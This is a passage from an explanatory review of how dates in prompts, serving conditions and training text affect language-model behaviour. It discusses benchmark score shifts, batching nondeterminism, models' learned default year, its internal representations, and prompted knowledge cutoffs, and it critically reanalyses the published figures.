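A difference of 12 questions out of 198 is a real change in the model's answers, but a score based on fewer questions is less stable, and this accounts for part of the contrast between GSM8K and MMLU. If changes to different questions are independent, as the coin-toss calculation suggests, the gap in points shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. With 285 questions, the average GSM8K gap would be about 5.3 points instead of 7.75, which is more than twice the MMLU gap instead of more than three times.

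On the full benchmarks, the same rule gives a rough estimate of the average gap between the two most extreme dates in a year: about 2.5 points for GSM8K and 0.3 for MMLU. Two ordinary days would differ by much less. A score on the full MMLU would therefore barely change with the date, even though many individual answers would.

The reordered ranking needs the same caution. With no date in the prompt, gpt-oss 120B scored 83.3% on MMLU and Qwen3-Next scored 82.6%, a difference of two questions on the 285-question test. On a test that short, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 2.4 points from the choice of questions alone, so the test could not have ranked these two models reliably, whatever the date in the prompt.

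Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also conclude that the date matters more than other technical sources of variation. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.78% across dates, compared with 0.61% when they changed how many questions the computer processed at once (the batch size), 0.52% when they changed the precision of its arithmetic, and 0.48% when they changed the graphics processor. But the last three figures come from only eight batch sizes, three precisions and three processors. Standard deviations from so few values are very uncertain, and the true figure for batch size could easily exceed 0.78%. Zahran and colleagues found almost no difference between the effects of date and batch size. Moving the date by one day changed a median of 4.3% of questions between right and wrong, and reducing the batch from 32 questions to 8 changed 4.2%.

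Unlike other settings, the date can change without anyone editing it. Zahran and colleagues examined 11 widely used evaluation packages and leaderboards and found that none fixed the date by default. They also checked 16 accepted papers that used models whose templates insert the current date. None stated the date, although 13 named the graphics processor.

On a short test, an unlucky pair of dates can give noticeably different scores. Zahran and colleagues picked out dates that strongly shifted each model's output and added them to their random ones. Across all these dates, the highest and lowest accuracies were a median of 6.2 points apart. The largest gap was for gpt-oss 20B on IFEval, a test of following instructions, where it scored 49.0% with one date and 72.9% with another. Even with the baseline date, this model got stuck and never produced a final answer on 29% of IFEval questions.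 Whether a reply finishes can depend on a single early word, so a test with many unfinished replies is especially unstable.

### A week of GPT-5.1

Researchers can write any date into the prompt of a downloadable model. When a model runs only on a company's servers, the company may add the real date to the prompt, and researchers then have to wait for the date to change. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 this way from December 3 to 9, 2025, with an empty system prompt, a temperature of zero and reasoning turned off.

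GPT-5.1's GPQA scores varied by up to 4%, or about 8 of 198 questions, across seven dates. The nine downloadable models had an average GPQA gap of 3.8 points across 365 dates. Testing fewer dates normally produces a much smaller gap, so GPT-5.1 was probably no steadier than the other models.

The researchers ran each test twice for each date, for a total of 42 runs, and got identical scores both times. Random variation within a day is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between dates. Experiments with downloadable models show that changing the date is enough to change scores, but the differences in the GPT-5.1 test could instead have come from changes OpenAI made to its software or hardware between days.

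### The same prompt at different hours

Some users suspect that chatbots get worse at busy times of day. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They sent the same physics problem ten times every three hours from August 5 to October 31, 2025. The prompt contained no date or time. They used a fixed version of the model through the API and set the temperature to 1, which made the answers vary randomly.

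The problem came from the German Physics Olympiad. One battery can power one bulb for a time *t*, and the model had to judge four statements about how long two batteries could power two bulbs in different circuits. The only true statement is that the bulbs last for about *t* when the batteries are in parallel and the bulbs are too. The model earned a quarter of a point for each statement it judged correctly. Over 6,930 answers, its average score was 0.632, with a standard deviation of 0.260.

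The researchers averaged each group of ten answers and used Fourier analysis to look for rhythms. This method breaks a series of measurements into regular waves of different lengths and calculates how strong each one is. To test whether a wave could be due to chance, they shuffled the measurements 1,000 times, which destroys any rhythm, and repeated the analysis each time. They counted a wave as significant if it was stronger than 95% of the waves of the same length in the shuffled data.

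Six waves passed, with lengths of 7.3 days, 5.5 days, 30.9 hours, 21.0 hours, 9.6 hours and 8.6 hours. There was no significant wave at 24 hours. Tschisgale and Wulff explain this by a daily rhythm that changes over the week, perhaps because weekends differ from weekdays. Multiplying a daily wave by a weekly one produces two new waves with the frequencies

1 ± 1/7 cycles per day,

which means lengths of 21.0 and 28.0 hours. They calculate that the six waves account for 20.3% of the variance in the averages, and that together they move the score by up to 0.139 on the scale from 0 to 1.

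The evidence for these rhythms is weak. The analysis tests about 88 wave lengths at the 5% significance level, with no correction for the number of tests. Chance alone should produce about four significant waves, and six or more would not be unusual. The wave at 21.0 hours fits the prediction well, but the one at 30.9 hours is 2.9 hours longer than the predicted 28.0. The researchers link the wave at 9.6 hours to a 12-hour rhythm that changes over the week, but that would produce waves of 11.2 and 12.9 hours.

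The amount of variation is a more serious problem. Averages of ten random answers vary even if the model never changes. The published numbers make it possible to compare this expected variation with the actual variation, since the strength of the six waves and their 20.3% share together imply the total variance:

```
standard deviation of single answers   = 0.260
expected for averages of ten answers   = 0.260 / √10        ≈ 0.082

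summed power of the six waves          = 0.00139
total variance of the averages         = 0.00139 / 0.203    ≈ 0.00686
actual standard deviation of averages  = √0.00686           ≈ 0.083
```

The averages varied almost exactly as much as they would if the model's performance were constant. If real rhythms had added a fifth of the variance on top of the random variation, the standard deviation would have been about 0.09. With around 700 averages, the estimate is precise enough to make rhythms of that size unlikely.

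The 20% figure can arise from noise because it adds up only the waves that the analysis selected for being strong. Six waves as weak as the weakest one selected would already total 18%. There may still be a small daily rhythm, but this study doesn't establish one, and a single problem about batteries is a narrow basis for a general claim.

*Agents of Discovery* (2025) reports a smaller check on another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, using the same prompt over five days that included a weekend. Responses came faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using the service, but average performance stayed about the same. Five days are too few to rule out a small effect on performance.

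### Server load, batching and updates

A hosted model can change while the user's prompt stays the same, even if a rhythm in GPT-4o's scores is unproven. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest server load as the likely cause of the variation in scores. When many people use a service at once, a provider could save computation by shortening prompts or sending some requests to a compressed model, either of which could make answers worse. They found the highest average scores at 9 a.m. German time, when most North Americans are asleep, but they call the link to server load speculative.

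Providers don't necessarily do this. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) states, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and the statement covers Claude but not GPT-4o. But it comes from a detailed account of the company's own mistakes, which also describes how quality can unintentionally vary with the actual time.

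From August 5, 2025, a fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer prompts. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they distributed work among servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. The system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people got a series of bad replies while others noticed nothing.

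Two more faults overlapped with it. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The other, in a shortcut for finding the most likely next tokens, sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only with certain model settings and batch sizes. Because batch size can depend on how many people are using a service, a fault like this could make quality vary with demand even if nobody decided to lower it. Anthropic doesn't report that quality varied on a daily cycle.

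Batching can also change replies when everything works as intended. A server saves time by processing several users' requests together, and the size of the batch varies with the load. The other users' text never enters the prompt, but the size of the batch can affect the order in which the computer adds numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order can change the total. With three significant digits, for instance, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and so does adding another 0.004. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01.

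Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* concludes, in a passage quoted by Willison, that nearly all hosted models give different replies to the same prompt at temperature zero mainly because load, and therefore batch size, varies. Chugh describes the AI company's experiment, in which a large Qwen3 model received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other 8 continued differently.

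An irrelevant date can change an answer through the same mechanism. But rounding doesn't systematically make answers worse, so it should make scores noisier without lowering them at busy hours. It would hardly have mattered in the GPT-4o study, because the temperature was 1 and the software was already picking tokens at random.

Providers could prevent these differences by making the order of additions independent of the batch, but this slows the model down. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) reports slowdowns of about 34% for LMSYS's software and 61.5% for Thinking Machines' version.

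Model updates don't explain a daily or weekly rhythm well, because scores would normally move to a new level after an update and stay there. Tschisgale and Wulff used a fixed version of GPT-4o and found no significant trend over the three months. OpenAI could still have changed the software around the model without changing the version number.

OpenAI may have added a hidden date to GPT-4o's prompt during the study, but the researchers don't establish whether it did. The date would have changed only at midnight, so it could not have caused rhythms of 8.6 or 9.6 hours. A weekly rhythm would also be hard to explain, because a date string doesn't repeat every seven days. To follow a weekly cycle, the model would have had to receive the day of the week or work it out. Based on the results for downloadable models, a hidden date would more likely have caused small, irregular jumps in scores from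 one day to the next.

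## How models learn which year it is

A model can treat a year as past or future even when its prompt contains no date. After the words "In 1960 there", it will almost certainly continue with "was" or "were". After "In 2040 there", it is more likely to continue with "will". The tense changes at some year in between, which is the default present the model learned in training. A date stated in the prompt has to override this default to change which years the model treats as past or future.

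In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), researchers at Stanford University, measured the default in two ways. The first uses verb tense. They gave each model the words "In [year] there" for every year in a range and compared the probabilities of five possible next words. The associative current year is the first year *y* for which

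P(was or were | "In *y* there") < P(is, are or will | "In *y* there").

The measure groups present and future together because English often uses the same verb for both, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The five words covered more than 90% of the next-token probability on average, so the measure misses few likely continuations.

The second measure, the declarative current year, is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. The researchers took the model's most probable answer to each of ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged them.

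### The tense changes near the end of the training text

The researchers first measured 13 base models. A base model has been through pre-training, the main stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. It has not had the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

The associative current year differed from the knowledge cutoff by 0.85 years on average. It was within one calendar year of the cutoff for 11 of the 13 models, and the other two changed tense two years too early. Six other sentence openings, such as "In [year] the choir", gave consistent results. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years, more than half of which came from one model that changed tense five years late.

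An older method of estimating a model's cutoff was off by 2.71 years. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) calculated each model's perplexity on monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia articles. Perplexity is low when the model gives a text a high probability, so they took the month with the lowest perplexity as the model's effective cutoff. However, they designed the method to find which version of a source a model had learned best, and that version can be much older than the newest training text. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's perplexity was lowest on versions from 2019. Cheng and colleagues traced such gaps to old pages in new web crawls and to near-copies that the deduplication software had missed. Much of the 2.71-year difference therefore reflects the training data rather than a mistake in the method.

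The figure of 0.85 years is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all 13 cutoffs fall in either 2020 or 2023, and guessing 2023 for every model would give an average error of only 1.15 years. Comparing the two groups gives better evidence. The five models with 2020 cutoffs changed tense in 2019 or 2020, and the eight with 2023 cutoffs changed tense between 2021 and 2024. The two ranges don't overlap, but several of the models share training data, so they aren't independent tests.

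### Why training text has this effect

People write about 2015 in the future tense before that year and in the past tense after it. Training text that ends in December 2023 includes eight years of writing that looks back on 2015, almost none that looks back on 2023, and none that looks back on 2030. In that text, the past tense therefore becomes less common than the present and future for years near the cutoff. A model that learned only how often each tense follows each year would change tense there too, even with no information about its cutoff.

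van Adrichem and colleagues tested this explanation on OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data. OLMo 2 has two stages of pre-training, first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, more carefully selected one. For each stage, the researchers took a sample of the data and counted tenses in two ways. One count included only the exact phrase "In [year] there" followed by one of the five verbs. The other included any sentence that contained both "in [year]" and one of the verbs. They then applied the definition of the associative current year to the counts as if they were a model's probabilities.

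| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion weights | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights | 2022 | 2024 |
| Count of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Count of verbs in the same sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

After the second stage, the years from the counts and the models differ by at most a year. After the first stage, the same-sentence count gives a year four or five years earlier than the models do. But the year in all four rows is later after the second stage than after the first, and the models' years stayed fairly stable within each stage. This is good evidence that the training text determines the models' year, although the second stage also changed the topics and quality of the text.

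The tense a model uses seems to depend more on the digits of the year than on when the event happened. The researchers also gave OLMo 2 models 29 prompts that named an event without its year, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those games took place in 2026, after the models' cutoff of December 2023, but the models still gave the past tense a higher probability. A model that worked out the date of the event and compared it with the present should have changed tense. The opening "During the" may favor the past, because people mostly use it to describe things that have happened. Still, the result suggests that the models learned to associate year numbers with tenses and do little reasoning about time.

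Models default to an earlier date when recalling facts than when choosing a verb tense. When the researchers asked the two base models about 18 recurring facts, such as the most recent host of the Summer Olympics, only 4% of the answers were current at the cutoff. Another 81% were correct for some earlier time, and the rest were invented.

*Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) found the same lag with 20,148 questions whose answers had changed repeatedly since 2000. Llama 2 has a cutoff of September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. Further training on answers from 2022, with no date in the prompts, improved its score for that year by up to 62%. The training questions were ones the model could already sometimes answer correctly, so it probably improved by using newer knowledge it already had. A model can therefore write as if it were 2023 and still name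 officeholders from several years earlier.

### The year a model gives comes from fine-tuning

Base models predict the current year poorly. After pre-training, the smaller OLMo 2 model's predictions averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts. The larger model's averaged 2016. Both models gave their predicted year a probability of only about 6%.

Both OLMo 2 models became more consistent after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which developers train a base model on example requests and good replies so that it learns to answer as a chatbot. They then answered 2023 to every prompt, with average probabilities of 60% and 53%. Some of this improvement may come from the different prompts, since the researchers gave unfinished sentences to base models and questions or instructions to fine-tuned ones.

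The most common year in the fine-tuning data was also 2023. To test whether the data caused the answer, van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller model again on altered versions of the data. One version left out every example with a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The model answered 2021, with a probability of 19%, on the nine prompts that produced a year. Since this data contained no years, 2021 must have come from pre-training. Learning to follow instructions was enough to make the answers agree, but the years in the data determined which year the model gave and made it more confident.

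In eight other versions, the researchers added a constant between −35 and +200 to the years in the data. The model's answer shifted by the same amount in seven versions and was off by one year in the eighth. This is strong evidence that the years in the data affect the model's answer, because they were the only intended difference between the versions.

### Years inside the model

For each token, a model calculates a long list of numbers, which it updates in a series of steps called layers. Researchers can read and change these numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of historical figures, the titles of creative works and news headlines through Llama 2 models, then looked for weighted sums of the numbers that would predict the date of each item. For the largest model, the sums explained 84% of the variation in the figures' years of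 death, 89% in the works' release dates and 75% in the headlines' dates. These results are for items that the researchers had not used to choose the weights.

The presence of this information doesn't prove that the model uses it. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore fixed the output of one neuron in a smaller Llama 2 model while the model completed sentences such as one saying that a song "was written in 19". Changing this output changed the decade the model predicted.

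*Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found a similar dependence in attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. Disabling certain heads made models worse at recalling facts tied to a particular year but did not harm their general abilities. The heads responded to "In 2004" and to other ways of expressing a year in words, which suggests they represent more than the digits.

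An, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer periods in *Time Travel Engine*. They found that Qwen2.5-14B's internal numbers follow a smooth curve across text from Old, Middle, Early Modern and Modern English. Pushing the numbers toward the Early Modern part of the curve made the model write "thou" and "hath". Researchers can therefore control the period of a model's language by changing its internal numbers, but the study is about historical style and thinking, not what the model treats as the present.

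Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, came closer to measuring a default present. They asked 12 models to rate the similarity of every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. People tend to distinguish moments close to the present more finely than distant ones, so a model that does the same should separate neighboring years most sharply around its own present. This point was 2024 for GPT-4o, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B, and 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B. The Llama result is a poor match for its training text, which runs to 2023. Only five of the models had a reasonably clear point, and Li and colleagues warn that other properties of the numbers affect the estimates.

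van Adrichem and colleagues looked for the part of the calculation that controls tense in the larger OLMo 2 model. They used a method that searches for a one-dimensional subspace, which is a single direction in the list of numbers, or in other words one weighted sum. For each test they ran two prompts, such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2030, there". They took the value of the weighted sum at the last token of 2030, put it in the corresponding place in the 1960 run, and let the calculation continue. If this value controls the tense, the model should now continue "In 1960, there" as if the year were 2030.

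Directions that worked existed in a range of layers, from the 4th to the 22nd. A randomly chosen direction succeeded in 14% of cases, the same as the share of pairs in which both years needed the same tense anyway. Values from phrases such as "In summary, there" mostly failed. Values from numbers in sums, such as 1945 in "7 * 8 + 1945", succeeded more than 90% of the time in early layers but much less often in later ones. The model seems to represent 1945 first as a number and only later as a year.

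They found no comparable pathway for the declarative year. When they switched off parts of the model one at a time, the parts that most affected the answer to "What is the current year?" differed from those that mattered for "Date today:". The first token was often the most influential, even when it was unrelated to time.

This is weaker evidence than the swaps, for two reasons. Unlike the tense prompt, the question about the current year contains no year to swap, so the researchers had to use a different method. They also measured only the first three digits of the answer, so they would have missed a change from 2023 to 2021. There may be a shared pathway for the declarative year that this method could not detect.

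### A stated year changes the answer more than the tense

The researchers tested stated years directly by putting "The current year is [target year]" in the system prompt of the smaller OLMo 2 model, using every year from 1900 to 2250. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave the target year in 50.7% of the 351 cases. A second version, fine-tuned on examples that included the system prompt "The current year is 2023", gave the target year in 94.6% of cases. It had evidently learned to use whatever year the system prompt stated, even though the system prompts in its training had stated only 2023.

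The models' use of tense hardly changed. The associative current year matched the target in 1.4% of cases after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7% after the special version. With 2008 in the system prompt, the model trained with the special version answered that the year was 2008 but still used the past tense for years up to 2019.

The next table gives the year at which the tense changed for eight targets with each of three methods. The first column of results is for the special version with the target in its prompt, the second is for the models fine-tuned on shifted years, and the third is for the model whose weights the researchers changed directly to alter the link between years and tenses.

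| Target year | Year in the prompt | Shifted fine-tuning | Edited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 2022 | 2020 | 1988 |
| 2005 | 2020 | 2020 | 1999 |
| 2008 | 2020 | 2020 | 2005 |
| 2017 | 2020 | 2020 | 2017 |
| 2029 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2024 | 2040 | 2041 |
| 2058 | 2030 | 2050 | 2060 |
| 2223 | 2023 | 2022 | 2223 |

Editing the weights moved the year implied by the model's tense to within six years of every target, but the model still answered 2022 or 2023 when asked for the year. A different edit, aimed at the answer, changed the answer but not the tense. This is the clearest evidence that the model's tense and its stated year depend on at least partly separate mechanisms.

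In the table, shifting years into the past had almost no effect on where the tense changes, but shifting them 18 or 35 years into the future moved that point most of the intended distance. The researchers nevertheless conclude that shifted fine-tuning fails to move the tense, since only one of the eight results matches exactly. The counting explanation would predict the difference between past and future shifts. Pre-training includes an enormous number of past-tense sentences about 2005, which a small amount of new text can't outweigh, but very few about 2040. A shift of 200 years puts most of the new past-tense sentences after 2100, so the years just after 2023 are unaffected and the tense still changes there.

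The 1.7% figure may also understate how much a stated year affects the model in normal use. It corresponds to six of the 351 targets, and all six must lie between 2019 and 2030 because the associative current year never fell outside that range. The range contains only 12 targets, so the tense matched the stated year about half the time within it. A chatbot is usually used within a few years of its cutoff, where its training text leaves the tense most uncertain and a stated year can most easily change it. The result for the full range mostly shows that the model does not write as if it were 1930 or 2200 when told that it is.

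A single year also can't describe everything that happens to the tense. With 2223 in the prompt, the ordinarily fine-tuned model first preferred the present or future in 2023. The researchers also report how far its tense probabilities were from the correct ones, using cross-entropy, the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability of the correct tense. If the past had been the less likely tense for all 200 years from 2023 to 2222, the result would have been:

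```
lowest possible contribution per year  = −log(0.5)           ≈ 0.69
lowest possible average                = 200 × 0.69 / 351    ≈ 0.39
reported average                                             = 0.30
```

The model must therefore have returned to the past tense for some of those years. The stated year may have caused this, or the model may use the past tense for distant years whatever year is stated, as science fiction often does.

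### Larger and newer models

van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the prompting test on nine models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families. The table gives the share of the 351 target years that each model matched exactly.

| Model | Year given when asked | Year at which the tense changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
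| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

A model whose tense always changed in the same year would match one target, or 0.3%. The largest Qwen3.5 model matched 187 targets. The stated year clearly controlled its tense over a wide range, so not all language models fail almost completely, as the small OLMo 2 model did. But the control was unreliable even in the Qwen3.5 model, even though it always gave the stated year when asked.

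Size alone doesn't explain the differences. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model did far worse on tense than the 2-billion-parameter one, and Gemma 3's best result came from its second-smallest model. With only one version of each size, it's hard to say whether the cause is the training data, the fine-tuning or the way each model handles the test prompt.

Requiring an exact match is also a strict standard. If a model switches tense one year away from the target, it fails, just as it would if the switch hadn't moved at all. The declarative score averages ten answers, so one story set in the wrong year can make an otherwise perfect set fail. This could be why Gemma 3 27B scored only 29.6%, although the researchers don't break down its answers.

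The largest of these models has 27 billion weights, so the results don't show how the biggest commercial models behave. The tense test also measures only the probability of the next word. A model that reasons before it answers might compare a year with the stated date and choose the right tense, even if it would favor the wrong one when answering immediately.

### Training on dated text

Most training text has no label showing when it was written. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) found in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that only 2.1% of sentences in a large collection of news articles mentioned the year the article appeared. Without dates, "LeBron James plays for the Cavaliers" and "LeBron James plays for the Lakers" conflict, and a model trained on both divides its probability between the two teams.

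Dhingra and colleagues trained T5, a language model from Google, to fill in missing names and dates in news sentences from 2010 to 2018. Before each sentence they put a prefix giving its year, such as "year: 2014". The model therefore learned P(*y* | *x*, *t*), the probability of the missing words *y* given the sentence *x* and the time *t*. They trained a second model on the same sentences without the prefix.

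They then tested both models on facts that change over time. Asked who chaired the Federal Reserve in 2019, the model without dates answered Janet Yellen, while the model with dates correctly answered Jerome Powell. Overall, the improvement was small. On a 0-to-100 scale of how closely answers matched the correct ones, dates raised the score from 28.1 to 29.6 for facts from 2010 to 2018, and from 19.8 to 22.2 for facts from 2019 and 2020, which the news training data did not cover. Neither model could predict facts that had changed after the training period. The gain for 2019 and 2020 came from facts that had stayed the same, which the model with dates was better at carrying forward.

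The model with dates also had more appropriate confidence about the future. As the researchers moved the year in the prefix from 2019 to 2029, its confidence in its 2018 answers fell faster for facts that had changed before than for facts that had not. This is closer to temporal inference than a change of tense is, because the prefix affected how much the model relied on old knowledge. But the model could also have learned this as an association, since its training data showed which kinds of facts change often.

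The stated year may have had so little effect on OLMo 2's tense because the model's special fine-tuning put the same year, 2023, before every example. The year could therefore help predict only answers about the year itself. Dhingra and colleagues instead paired each year with text written in that year, so the prefix helped predict all kinds of words.

Later projects separate the years more strictly. *TiMoE* (2025) combines models trained on different periods and switches off any trained on data from after a timestamp, which is supplied separately from the question. Its best versions scored about 3% higher on time-sensitive questions than ordinary models of similar size that had the date in their prompts. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes 12 models, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, with one cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024. These models would allow a much better test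 of the counting explanation than 13 models with cutoffs in only two years. If the explanation is right, the year at which the tense changes should be about one year later in each successive model.

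## Stated dates that conflict with what the model knows

A stated date can conflict with a model's knowledge in two ways. It can be earlier than events in the training text, so the model has to answer as if those events had not happened. It can also be later than the date the model would otherwise use, so the model has to account for the time that has passed since its training text ended.

Researchers may state an earlier date in a prompt to try to keep a language model from using what it learned about later events. For example, a model tested on predicting share prices from 2015 may have read those prices during training, so a good score could come from memory. Training a new model on older text would avoid the problem but costs far more than writing a prompt. Researchers can instead use a prompted knowledge cutoff, which is an instruction to answer as if the model's knowledge ended on a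 given date.

### Direct questions and indirect consequences

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of this instruction in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* The first tells the model to use only knowledge that was public before a given year, to "think silently", and to reply with only the answer. The second forbids any reasoning about later events, even if they feel obvious.

The researchers wrote three sets of questions. The 675 factual questions have answers that changed because of a particular event. The 303 semantic questions ask what a word means. With a cutoff around 2010, for example, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock, not a video app. The 689 counterfactual questions ask about something that a later event affected, without mentioning that event. One, with a cutoff of 2018, asks in which year Tokyo held the Olympics. The right answer is 2020, the planned date,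 because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games until 2021.

On the factual and counterfactual questions, the instruction counted as successful if it changed the model's answer. Three ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, averaged 82.5% on the factual questions, 70.0% on the semantic ones and 19.2% on the counterfactual ones. The table gives the published results for the first prompt, including those for two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

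| Model | Factual | Semantic | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.6% | 57.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 74.6% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1% | 66.7% | 72.3% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 89.9% | 56.8% | 47.8% |

The semantic results are weaker than they look. To score a definition, the researchers measured how similar it was to the word's old and new meanings (the function cos below) and calculated

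s = cos(reply, old) / (cos(reply, old) + cos(reply, new)).

The instruction counted as successful if it raised *s* by any amount. Random rewording of the definition would raise *s* about half the time, so the natural baseline is 50%. The success rates for o3 and DeepSeek-V3 were not far above that.

The factual results are too high to be explained by the mere presence of extra tokens in the prompt, since the irrelevant dates that Zahran and colleagues tested typically changed only 6.6% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. But an effect of that size could account for a good part of the 14% or 15% that the ordinary models scored on the counterfactual questions. Some questions are also faulty. For example, the answer key for one question says that Greenland belongs to the European Economic Community unless the model's cutoff is 1970. Greenland left in 1985, so the correct answer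 is no with or without the cutoff.

A learned association could be enough for many of the factual questions, since training text contains many sentences about who was president in 2022 and the instruction puts that year in the prompt. For the Tokyo question, the model has to infer that the pandemic delayed the Games to 2021, that the pandemic came after 2018, and that the Games would otherwise have kept to their four-year schedule. An ordinary model can do little of this reasoning when it must answer immediately. The instruction to think silently doesn't help, because such a model cannot write out intermediate steps without including them in its answer.

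The gap between DeepSeek's two models supports this explanation. R1 changed its answer almost five times as often as V3, even though DeepSeek trained both from the same base model. An association learned from the pre-training text should have been available to both models, so the gap looks like temporal inference, although R1's later training differed in other ways too.

### Writing down the wrong facts first

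Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* that telling an ordinary model to think step by step often makes its answers worse, even if written reasoning helps R1. They reused the three question sets and the first prompt, then compared several things the model could write before its answer. In one version, the model wrote a short sentence restating its cutoff. In another, it also wrote a sentence of relevant facts, with their years, that were valid at the cutoff.

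The table shows results for the counterfactual questions. Asai and colleagues scored them more strictly here, requiring the correct answer under the cutoff, not just a different one.

| Written before the answer | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| Cutoff restated | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
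| Cutoff restated, then dated facts | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

The researchers suggest that open-ended reasoning leads the model to recall what happened after the cutoff. Once GPT-4o has written that the pandemic postponed the Games, 2021 becomes a very likely answer, because the model calculates its answer from text that includes those words. A sentence restating the cutoff makes 2020 more likely in the same way. This would also fit the result for gpt-oss, where the extra phrase made almost no difference, because gpt-oss is a reasoning model that already writes out its steps.

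GPT-4o's starting score is much higher here than in the first study. On the older and more lenient measure it scored 56.7%, compared with 14.4% for Gao and colleagues. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a cutoff. This removes cases in which a model already gave the older answer and so had nothing to change. But even if all the earlier successes survived the filter, it could explain the whole difference only by removing three quarters of the questions:

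```
successes in the first study        = 14.4% of 689    ≈ 99
questions left if these are 56.7%   = 99 / 0.567      ≈ 175, or 25% of 689
```

Whatever the cause, the success rate on these questions depends as much on which ones were selected as on the model. Comparisons within each table are more reliable.

Asai and colleagues also asked Llama 3.3 70B about 900 events from the 13th to the 21st century, all of which it could date correctly. They set the cutoff zero to nine years before each event and asked whether an event of that name had ever occurred. The model correctly answered no 72% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% of the time with both added sentences. However, because the right answer was always no, a model that had only become more inclined to deny things would also score well. Asking about events from before the cutoff, where the right answer is yes, would expose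 this.

### How often later facts leak into answers

The *ExAnte* benchmark measures leakage, which is the use of information from after a stated cutoff. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used it to test three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the questions about single events and share prices, they first asked each model without a cutoff, and counted a leak only if the model had answered correctly without one.

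One of the four tasks asks for the exact date of an unpredictable event, such as a disaster, that happened a week, a month or a year after the stated date. The only answer without leakage is that the model cannot know. The table gives the share of answers that leaked with three kinds of prompt. The first only states the date. The second also tells the model not to use later information. In the third, the model answers the first prompt, checks its answer for leakage and tries again if it finds any.

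| Model and prompt | One week | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, date only | 67.3% | 34.0% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o, explicit ban | 38.0% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, self-check | 34.1% | 22.3% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date only | 60.3% | 34.8% | 27.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, explicit ban | 26.7% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-check | 2.7% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, date only | 97.4% | 96.6% | 86.1% |
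| Gemini 1.5 Pro, explicit ban | 97.7% | 94.4% | 71.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, self-check | 20.0% | 7.1% | 3.8% |

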